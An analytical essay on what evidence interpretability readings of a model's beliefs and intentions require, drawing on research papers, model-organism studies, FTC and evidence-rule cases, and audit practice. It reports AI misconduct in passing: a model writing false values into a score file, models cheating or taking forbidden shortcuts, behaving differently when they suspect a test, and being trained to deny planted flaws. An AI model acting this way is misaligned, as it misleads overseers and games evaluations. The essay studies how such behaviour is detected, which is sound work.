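Even a perfect score on an intervention test may not show what a network is doing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could try an enormous number of possible explanations. One task was to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is.

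In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, the team found 85 sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The team then took two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that responded to swaps exactly as each procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

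As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the team trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may have fewer explanations than we would expect from their size. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not carry over to language models, but they reasonably want anyone who assumes they don't to show why.

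Some philosophers doubt that a network has a single right explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability with biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies molecules, and neither description is the only correct one. This is a good reply when the explanations are compatible, but the ones Méloux's team counted are at the same level of detail and contradict one another.

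The choice between rival explanations matters in practice when they predict different behaviour. "The model suspects a test" and "the model recognises the format of a benchmark" may predict the same behaviour on every benchmark, so researchers should compare them using a test that looks like ordinary use, where their predictions differ.

### Do planted secrets resemble natural ones?

Researchers know which flaw a model organism has because they planted it, so they can check whether a tool detects it. They can also count false alarms by running the tool on a matched model without the flaw. But a tool's score on planted flaws indicates how well it will detect natural ones only if both kinds involve similar internal states.

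Deliberately adding a flaw to a model can leave traces besides the flaw itself. Researchers often add it near the end of training, using many documents on one subject. In Anthropic's model that learned to cheat, the documents about cheating were enough to produce many of the suspicious words in the J-lens output. A tool can therefore score well by detecting the effects of the documents rather than the flaw. The NLA method that revealed most models' secret words also had an unusual advantage, because it subtracted the original model's activations. When a flaw develops during ordinary training, there is no earlier version of the model that differs only in lacking the flaw.

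Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers usually train a model organism to deny its flaw, whereas a model that develops one by accident may have no training in hiding it. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Results vary from one artificial flaw to another. Apollo's type of probe did far better on lies that researchers had requested than on lies they had trained into the model. If a detector doesn't transfer between two kinds of lie that researchers created, there is little reason to assume that it transfers to lies that arise without their involvement. Brain-scan lie detection had the same difficulty when researchers moved from stolen rings to a staged crime.

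Model organisms are still very useful for comparing tools and rejecting bad ones. A tool that usually misses a planted secret, even when its users know which layer to examine, is a poor basis for declaring a model safe. Flaws that arose by accident and that researchers later confirmed by other means would make a better final test. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, and the team traced the fault to the training data. But a test built from such flaws would include only those that somebody managed to find.

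### What a belief requires

A pattern that researchers find inside a model may not be a belief, even if the model uses it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, propositions and propositional attitudes. A concept is something like *test*. A proposition combines concepts into a claim that can be true or false, such as *this is a test*. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

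Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition doesn't show whether the state is a belief or an intention, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has the war as its goal. The J-lens lists single words, so its output gives concepts but not propositions or attitudes such as belief and intention. An NLA writes whole sentences, but the verbaliser may have added the grammar and the attitude.

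Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it gives the same verdict when someone rephrases a sentence and the opposite verdict on the negation, and it also works for combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail.
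- Use: the model relies on it when it decides what to output.

Each of these criteria is a matter of degree, and none is enough on its own. Azaria and Mitchell relied only on accuracy and Burns and colleagues mainly on coherence, and both truth probes failed on negated sentences.

The third and fourth criteria guard against mistaking the reader's knowledge for the subject's. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining the brain of someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could combine the brain's responses to various strings of letters into a pattern that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb. The person still wouldn't know what a German verb looks like; that knowledge would be in the mind-reader's method of combining the responses.

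Chalmers describes two experiments that show how far a representation can meet these criteria. In one, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found patterns that indicated which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed a pattern from black to white, the network's moves suited the altered board. In the other, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name, so the edit had changed less of its behaviour than a change of belief should.

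Some philosophers start from behaviour instead. On a dispositional view, believing that it is raining is largely a matter of being ready to act as if it is, by taking an umbrella or answering "yes" when asked. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs make the best sense of what it does. Donald Davidson limits the interpreter to evidence from behaviour, while David Lewis allows all the physical facts, which for a model would include its activations. On any of these views, a neat internal pattern for "test" is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing that a test is under way.

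In practice these approaches overlap a lot, because Herrmann and Levinstein also require the representation to affect behaviour. They give different answers when a model consistently acts as though it were in a test but no single internal pattern accounts for this. An interpretationist could call that a belief, while someone using the four criteria would have no representation to assess. The interpretationist's answer is more useful to an evaluator here, because the model's test results would be unreliable wherever the information was stored.

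### Does a model believe that it is being tested?

The table applies the four criteria to the experiments on evaluation awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires of "this is a test" | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern appears when the model has good reason to suspect a test | Probes separate tests from real use, but may rely on layout or on the source of the prompts |
| Coherence | Rephrasing a prompt makes no difference, and "this is real" becomes less likely as "this is a test" becomes more likely | For Gemma 2 9B, a probe still worked after rephrasing, but the model's own answers got much worse |
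| Uniformity | One method works for conversation, coding and long tasks | Devbunova's first probe failed when the format changed |
| Use | The pattern affects what the model does | Pushing at three layers changed Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, while pushing at one layer barely affected three models |

Accuracy is a tricky criterion for evaluation awareness, because a model can be wrong about whether it is being tested. If it mistakes a realistic test for ordinary use, a good belief detector should report that false belief. A probe that correctly identifies the test may be detecting something the model hasn't noticed. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, but preferred accuracy because reasonableness is usually hard to check. Reasonableness is easier to check in this case, because researchers write the prompt and so control most of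 the evidence. They could add a clue that the conversation is a test and see whether the pattern the probe detects appears, then add a convincing innocent explanation for the clue and see whether the pattern fades.

They would also have to rule out other attitudes. A model helping a user design an evaluation has to represent tests without believing that it is in one. They could compare a real test with cases where the model is asked to suppose that it is being tested, or to write a story about a test. If the pattern is as strong in those cases as in the real test, it doesn't distinguish belief from supposition.

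On this evidence, it is fair to say that the smaller open models represent signs of a test and can act on them, but nobody has shown that they believe they are being tested. Newer models may well come closer to having that belief. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut much less often when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark, so the information clearly affected its behaviour. However, no published evidence shows that a single internal pattern explains both this change and the model's remarks about tests.

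### What an intention adds

A student can believe that an exam is under way without caring about the result. An intention to pass also requires a goal, a plan for reaching it, and enough control over behaviour to act differently when the plan stops working. For example, someone who intends to catch a train will take another road if the usual one is closed.

Chalmers describes a principle that says, roughly, that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Researchers can therefore test whether a model has a supposed goal by changing what it believes about the consequences of its actions and seeing whether it switches to whatever now serves that goal. Fable 5.2's good behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The model may intend to pass the test, want to follow the user's rules, or have learned to be careful whenever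 a prompt resembles a test.

| Situation | Intends to pass | Wants to follow the rules | Has learned a reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test that rewards obeying the rules | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| A test that rewards the forbidden shortcut | Takes the shortcut | Obeys | Obeys |
| The same rules, with no sign of a test | May take the shortcut | Obeys | May take the shortcut |

Researchers can't tell the explanations apart in the first situation, which is the usual one. The second lets them identify a model that intends to pass, provided the model understands how the test works. The third then lets them tell a rule-follower from a model with a reflex. An activation reading could add to this evidence if the researchers said in advance which pattern should appear in each case.

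Intending a result is also different from foreseeing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 typed false values into a score file, it may have aimed to mislead whoever read the file, or it may have treated a higher score as the task while representing that the numbers were false. Researchers could repeat the task and tell the model that the reader will recalculate the score from the original data. If the model aimed to mislead, it should drop the edit or look for another way to mislead the reader. If it aimed only for a higher number in the file, it would probably make the same edit. The result would be better evidence of an intention than the word "manipulation" in the J-lens output.

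Dehaene and colleagues are more willing to see intentions in such readings. They treat the J-lens's results as offering "considerable insight" into what Claude thinks, and repeat Anthropic's description of one pattern as "a representation of deceptive intent". But a representation *of* deceptive intent may not be an intention to deceive, just as a novelist can represent a murderer's intentions without sharing them. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish the internal pattern that carries information from what the information is about, and calling both "the deception feature" obscures that distinction.

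Human intentions can last for years, but a model without a memory system starts every conversation afresh. A plan that spans several conversations would have to be stored in the model's weights or in files it can read later, or the model would have to form it again each time. Investigators can't tell which of these is happening from the activations in one conversation. They would have to compare many conversations and read the model's files.

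### Chimpanzees and thermostats

The 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people took this as a new name for the swan, but Washoe may have been naming the water and then the bird. Another chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to produce sentences until Herbert Terrace studied video recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

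The warning applies well to single words from an activation reading. The word "manipulation" appearing at the moment of a false edit is striking in the same way as an ape signing "water bird" near a swan. In both cases, an observer needs to know how often the same word or sign appears when there is no false edit or swan.

Refusing to use mental terms can mislead as well. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that critics who say a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to keep track of the truth about many things because this helped them reproduce. A model might likewise represent what is true because this helps it predict text. Goedecke adds that nobody has a precise account of what "belief" refers to in human brains either, yet the word is useful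 for predicting what people will do. If a model keeps finding new ways to reach a result after its developers block the old ones, they can predict its next move better by describing it as having a goal than by listing the tokens it produced.

Chalmers suggests speaking of an AI system's goals and its model of the world without assuming that it has a mind. This avoids the argument about consciousness, but the standard is so low that a thermostat meets it, since it acts to bring a room to 70 degrees. A thermostat can't look for another source of heat when the boiler breaks. Someone who says that a model has a goal should therefore say which obstacles the model has overcome in pursuing it, and in how many different situations.

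## What evidence should a claim about a model's thoughts require?

The evidence needed for a claim about a model's thoughts depends on how much is claimed about the model and on what people will do if they accept the claim. A reading of the model's activations can be good enough to justify a researcher spending an afternoon on it, but not good enough to stop a release or persuade a jury. Most existing rules and proposals deal with only one kind of use.

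### Reporting steps for researchers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a detailed proposal for research papers. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should be able to answer questions about the network, such as what the network would do if someone switched off a component. An explanation *e* is good if it has a low average error:

error of *e* = average, over the questions *q*, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

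*D* measures how far apart two answers are. The proposal asks researchers to:

1. Declare the behaviour they want to explain, the texts and questions they will use, the types of explanation they will consider, and their choice of *D*.
2. Report the error of the best explanation they found. If it is high, the whole type of explanation may be unsuitable.
3. Work out whether other explanations do equally well, and if so report all of them.
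4. Estimate the uncertainty, for instance by repeating the analysis with other data and other reasonable choices.
5. Test the result against computational nulls.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

The third step would change many papers. If researchers had tested a model only on benchmark questions and attributed its caution to suspicion that it was being tested, they would also have to report that it might be recognising the question format instead. Asking fewer questions would not remove this requirement, because dropping a question never rules out an explanation that already fits the results.

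The authors accept that researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, and ask only that they disclose the choice. That is reasonable when the readers are specialists who can spot the problem, but a customer or juror probably wouldn't. The steps are also the same however the result will be used, except that exploratory work is exempt.

### What an advertiser has to prove

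American consumer law puts the burden of proof on the seller. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of misleading customers about its AI Content Detector, which judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, hardly better than chance. Workado said it had developed the detector with material including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that it had been trained to classify only academic writing.

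Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order by a vote of three to none. The order bars Workado from advertising how well its AI detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence and submit four annual compliance reports.

The burden of proof is especially important for claims about what a model thinks. Anyone can check an AI detector by giving it texts of known origin, but nobody has an independent record of a model's beliefs. Without that record, critics could almost never prove such a claim false. Requiring the company to have evidence before it makes the claim leaves the company to deal with the missing record.

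Nobody yet knows how much evidence would be enough. Crowell's law firm alert *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. A startup that sold a lie detector for language models and stated what share of lies it catches would be in much the same position as Workado. I doubt that the FTC would treat Anthropic's phrase "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" the same way, because the phrase describes a research method that Anthropic gives away and includes no accuracy figure.

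### Rule 707 and AI evidence in court

Rule 702 allows judges to examine an expert's methods, including any AI tool the expert relied on. It doesn't clearly apply when a witness without expertise reports an AI system's conclusion. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin. A police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, and no rule of evidence directly prevents this testimony.

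The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close the gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to the AI's output. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the latest draft. A party offering such output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. The explanatory note suggests that judges consider, among other things:

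- whether the training data represent the people or situations in the case
- whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works

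Anthropic's readings of Claude would run into trouble over access, and Semrau's scans would have failed for lack of validation in similar circumstances.

Under the note, a judge should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain it, but an expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and presenting validation studies that found a low error rate. This compromise is sensible for a tool that predicts something checkable, such as whether an agent has falsified a record. It helps much less with a claim about belief, because nobody has a set of known answers to test it against.

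No court will apply Rule 707 soon. In public comments, which closed in February 2026, some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee revised the draft in May but chose not to advance it. According to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer, the committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule was necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any form of the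 rule was more than three years from taking effect.

The delay probably matters less for interpretability than for facial recognition or similar tools. A company that wanted to show a jury what an NLA wrote about its model would almost certainly have a researcher explain it, and Rule 702 would apply. The draft note is still a good list of questions, even if the rule never passes.

### Audits without an agreed standard

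Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to document adversarial testing. It sets no separate standard for readings of a model's internals. A developer could presumably include such readings in its evaluations, but "state of the art" is an undemanding requirement in a young field, where the best available lie detector may still miss most lies.

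The White House Accord is more about who checks the developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Federal legislation may follow, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors may therefore sign contracts before they know which standards the companies' controls have to meet.

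People who sell audits have noticed the lack of rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would protect those who do the work properly from cheaper rivals who don't. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would presumably benefit from stricter rules, but the concern is fair. As with audits of neuromarketing firms, an AI auditor could confirm that a developer ran the J-lens on every model before release without finding out how strong the evidence from a clean result was.

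### Tests for each claim and each use

The two tables below are a synthesis that no regulator or research group has adopted, and other people could reasonably set some of the standards higher or lower. The tests come from the research and legal cases described so far, and the first table lists each test with its sources.

| Test | Mistake it can reveal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Count every place searched | Finding a striking word only because someone looked at thousands | Bennett and colleagues' dead salmon |
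| Shuffled labels and random weights | Crediting the model with what any network would show | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Held-out data from a new source | Detecting a format or a dataset | Devbunova |
| Text-only baseline | Crediting activations with what the transcript already reveals | *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* |
| Error rates at a realistic base rate | Trusting alarms that are nearly all false | The National Research Council's polygraph review |
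| Planted flaws | Trusting a tool that misses most flaws | Cooney and colleagues; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Random pushes of equal size | Mistaking general disruption for a specific effect | Nayan and colleagues |
| Removing likely backups together | Concluding that the model doesn't use a component | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Checking the route in unaltered runs | Creating an effect through a normally unused route | Makelov and colleagues |
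| Rephrasing, negation and new subjects | Calling a narrow pattern a belief | Herrmann and Levinstein |
| Supposing and discussing | Confusing a belief with another attitude | Chalmers's distinction between attitudes |
| Predicting answers to edited prompts | Giving a plausible reason that isn't the real one | *Would this change your answer?* |
| Changing what pays | Calling a reflex an intention | Smith and colleagues; Chalmers |
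| Predictions registered in advance | Choosing the analysis after seeing the result | Reforms in brain imaging |
| Repetition by outsiders, with every result disclosed | Reporting only the favourable readings | Furman's draft note; the Semrau ruling |

The second table assigns the requirements to claims and uses. They are cumulative, so each cell also includes everything above it and everything to its left.

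| Claim | Research lead | Internal monitoring | Release decision | Sale or testimony to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | Report how many layers, tokens and words someone searched | Held-out data from a new source; text-only baseline; false alarms on real traffic at its base rate | Shuffled labels and random weights; catch rate on planted flaws, with its margin of error | Independent replication on data like the customer's, or like the case before the court |
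| The model uses it | Name an intervention that could show otherwise | Run the intervention, alongside random pushes of equal size | Remove likely backups together; check the route in unaltered runs | Outsiders choose the prompts and run the interventions |
| The model believes it | Name a rival explanation | Rephrase, negate and change the subject | Compare believing with supposing and discussing; predict answers to edited prompts better than from the transcript alone | Register the predictions before outsiders test them |
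| The model intends it | Describe a situation in which the rivals predict different conduct | Have people check flagged cases against what the model did | Change which conduct serves the supposed goal, and see whether the model switches | Outsiders design new situations and disclose every result |

A claim used only as a research lead needs very little evidence, because the next experiment will show whether the lead was good. The researchers who found the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian answers started from NLA text they could not verify. Under the standards in the table, researchers in their position need only keep track of how much they searched and think of another explanation.

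For monitoring, a developer should usually make only the claim in the top row. A probe that flags runs for a person to read is worth having if enough of the flagged runs turn out to be bad. Also claiming that the model "knew" would require more tests without improving the monitoring.

The lower rows start to matter in a release decision. A model that cheated because it misunderstood a task may need clearer instructions, but one that cheated to mislead its overseers may need new training or may not be fit for release.

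### Did Claude believe it was being tested?

The claim that Claude Opus 4.6 believed, on 26% of coding problems, that it was being tested is based on NLA descriptions of 50 tokens in each SWE-bench transcript.

The claim easily meets the standard of evidence for a research lead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported how many tokens they sampled, and an obvious rival explanation is that Claude recognised the benchmark's format.

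Monitoring would require error rates. The two flags among Anthropic's 50 Claude Code transcripts put the false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, with 95% confidence. The catch rate is unknown, because nobody has a collection of transcripts in which they know that Claude suspected a test. Both rates affect what the 26% means. If the tool flags a share *s* of the transcripts in which Claude suspects a test and a share *f* of the others, then

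true share = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

| False-alarm rate | True share if the tool catches every case | True share if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 51% |
| 4% | 23% | 48% |
| 14% | 14% | 33% |

So the same 26% could mean a true share of 14% or about half. This range assumes that false alarms are no more common on SWE-bench than in Anthropic's own coding sessions. If the benchmark's format triggers most of the flags, the true share could be close to zero.

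A text-only baseline would help. Another language model could read the same transcripts up to the same 50 tokens and guess whether each problem came from a benchmark. If it flagged the same transcripts as the NLA, the activations would have added little beyond the text.

The evidence that Claude *used* the suspicion is weaker. Pushing the activations towards "test" made the NLA mention tests more often, but that doesn't establish whether it changed the code Claude wrote. Someone could check by removing the pattern while Claude works on SWE-bench problems, then comparing its solutions and any shortcuts with those from unaltered runs and from runs with random pushes of the same size.

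To test whether a model believes it is being evaluated, researchers could take real requests from Anthropic's engineers, rewrite them in the benchmark's format and add convincing evidence that the work is real. They could also disguise benchmark problems as ordinary requests but include a clue that they are a test. In both cases, a belief should change with the evidence, while recognition of a format should change with the format. The team's own rewriting experiment made both the format and the evidence more realistic at once, so it couldn't distinguish belief from format recognition.

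A more defensible wording would be: "NLA descriptions indicated awareness of a test in 26% of SWE-bench transcripts, compared with 4% of 50 internal coding sessions." That gives Anthropic enough reason to suspect that the benchmark is unrepresentative and to work on less recognisable tests, but it would not justify telling a court what Claude believed. Outsiders would need access to Claude's activations to repeat the measurement.

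### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers will think the standards in these tables are too strict. On the pragmatic view, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely adopted, the main question is whether a tool helps with a task that matters. If a probe reliably finds coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, a developer should use it, even if nobody agrees on what it detects.

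I think this is right for monitoring, and the top row requires little more than evidence of usefulness. But researchers have to measure usefulness properly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares much of the pragmatic outlook, and points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious results if it has no null and no estimate of uncertainty. A tool's success at a task also doesn't show that its labels are true, just as a correct sales forecast doesn't show that an "engagement" score measures engagement.

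In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise the more basic objection that trying to reverse-engineer models is mostly a waste of effort. A large model's weights fill terabytes. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what those weights do, we should be able to build a far smaller model that does the same job. Any explanation short enough to read will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

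They also think the field has a poor record. Researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried another dataset. A team at DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task, and those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

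This is a good argument against expecting a complete and readable explanation of a large model, but a weaker one against narrow claims. A doctor can find out why a patient has a fever without being able to explain the whole body, and researchers may be able to find out whether a model noticed a particular clue without explaining everything else it does. Hendrycks and Hiscott were also writing before NLAs and the J-lens. Their verdict of "roughly nonexistent" returns now looks too harsh, since tracing Claude's Russian answers to faulty training data was a real but modest return.

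Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer to study patterns across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and to strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks has helped to develop this approach, known as representation engineering. It may well be more practical, but it still needs these tests. A pattern for honesty is much like a probe, and Apollo's probe for deception responded partly to instructions to deceive. If unusual cases are the dangerous ones, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, researchers should test such a pattern on them before anyone relies on it.

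I worry more about the objection that strict standards could lead developers to ignore warnings they need, especially if models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Suppose the J-lens shows "manipulation" a few days before a planned release. A team that insisted on every test in the bottom row would still be designing experiments on release day, and might decide that nothing had been proved and release the model.

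### Alarms and all-clears

That would misuse the standard, because an alarm and an all-clear need different evidence. The example here uses two imaginary tools and a model with a 1% chance of having a dangerous hidden motive. The 15% catch rate is the best result for the NLA auditor that looked for a planted motive, but the false-alarm rate beside it is a guess.

| Tool | Flaws caught | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after no alarm |
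|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most flaws but rarely gives a false alarm | 15% | 1% | 13% | 0.9% |
| Catches nearly all flaws but often gives a false alarm | 99% | 50% | 2% | 0.02% |

An alarm is persuasive mainly when false alarms are rare, and an all-clear is persuasive only when missed flaws are rare. An alarm from the first tool is therefore worth taking seriously, but an all-clear from it means almost nothing. The reverse is true of the second tool.

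The costs of a mistake also differ. Suppose a two-week pause costs $20 million, and finding the flaw before release rather than after would save $1 billion. The pause is worth it whenever the chance of a flaw is above 2% (20 ÷ 1,000). An alarm from the first tool raises the chance to 13%, so the developer should pause, even though about 87% of such alarms would be false. It can do so without first establishing that the model intended anything, and should use the two weeks to read the transcripts and run the tests needed to justify the word "intended".

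An all-clear has to meet a much higher standard if people are going to rely on it. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 5% of planted flaws, researchers would need to plant 59 and catch every one (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). To show that it misses fewer than 1%, they would need to plant and catch 299. Either result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and to models that haven't learned to evade the tool. No published test of an NLA or a lie-detection probe comes close to this standard. For now, a developer can report that its tools found nothing, but shouldn't offer that as a reason to believe the model has no flaws.

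Low standards for alarms also cause problems. A team that investigates hundreds of false alarms will start to ignore them, and a company under pressure to release can always find an innocent explanation for a single word. Developers could guard against both by writing down before an audit which readings will trigger a pause and who can overrule it, and by recording how many past alarms turned out to be real. A company needs only a plausible risk to pause a release because of the word "manipulation", but it needs much stronger evidence to announce that its model intended to deceive people, which is the strongest claim in the table and one the audience can't check.
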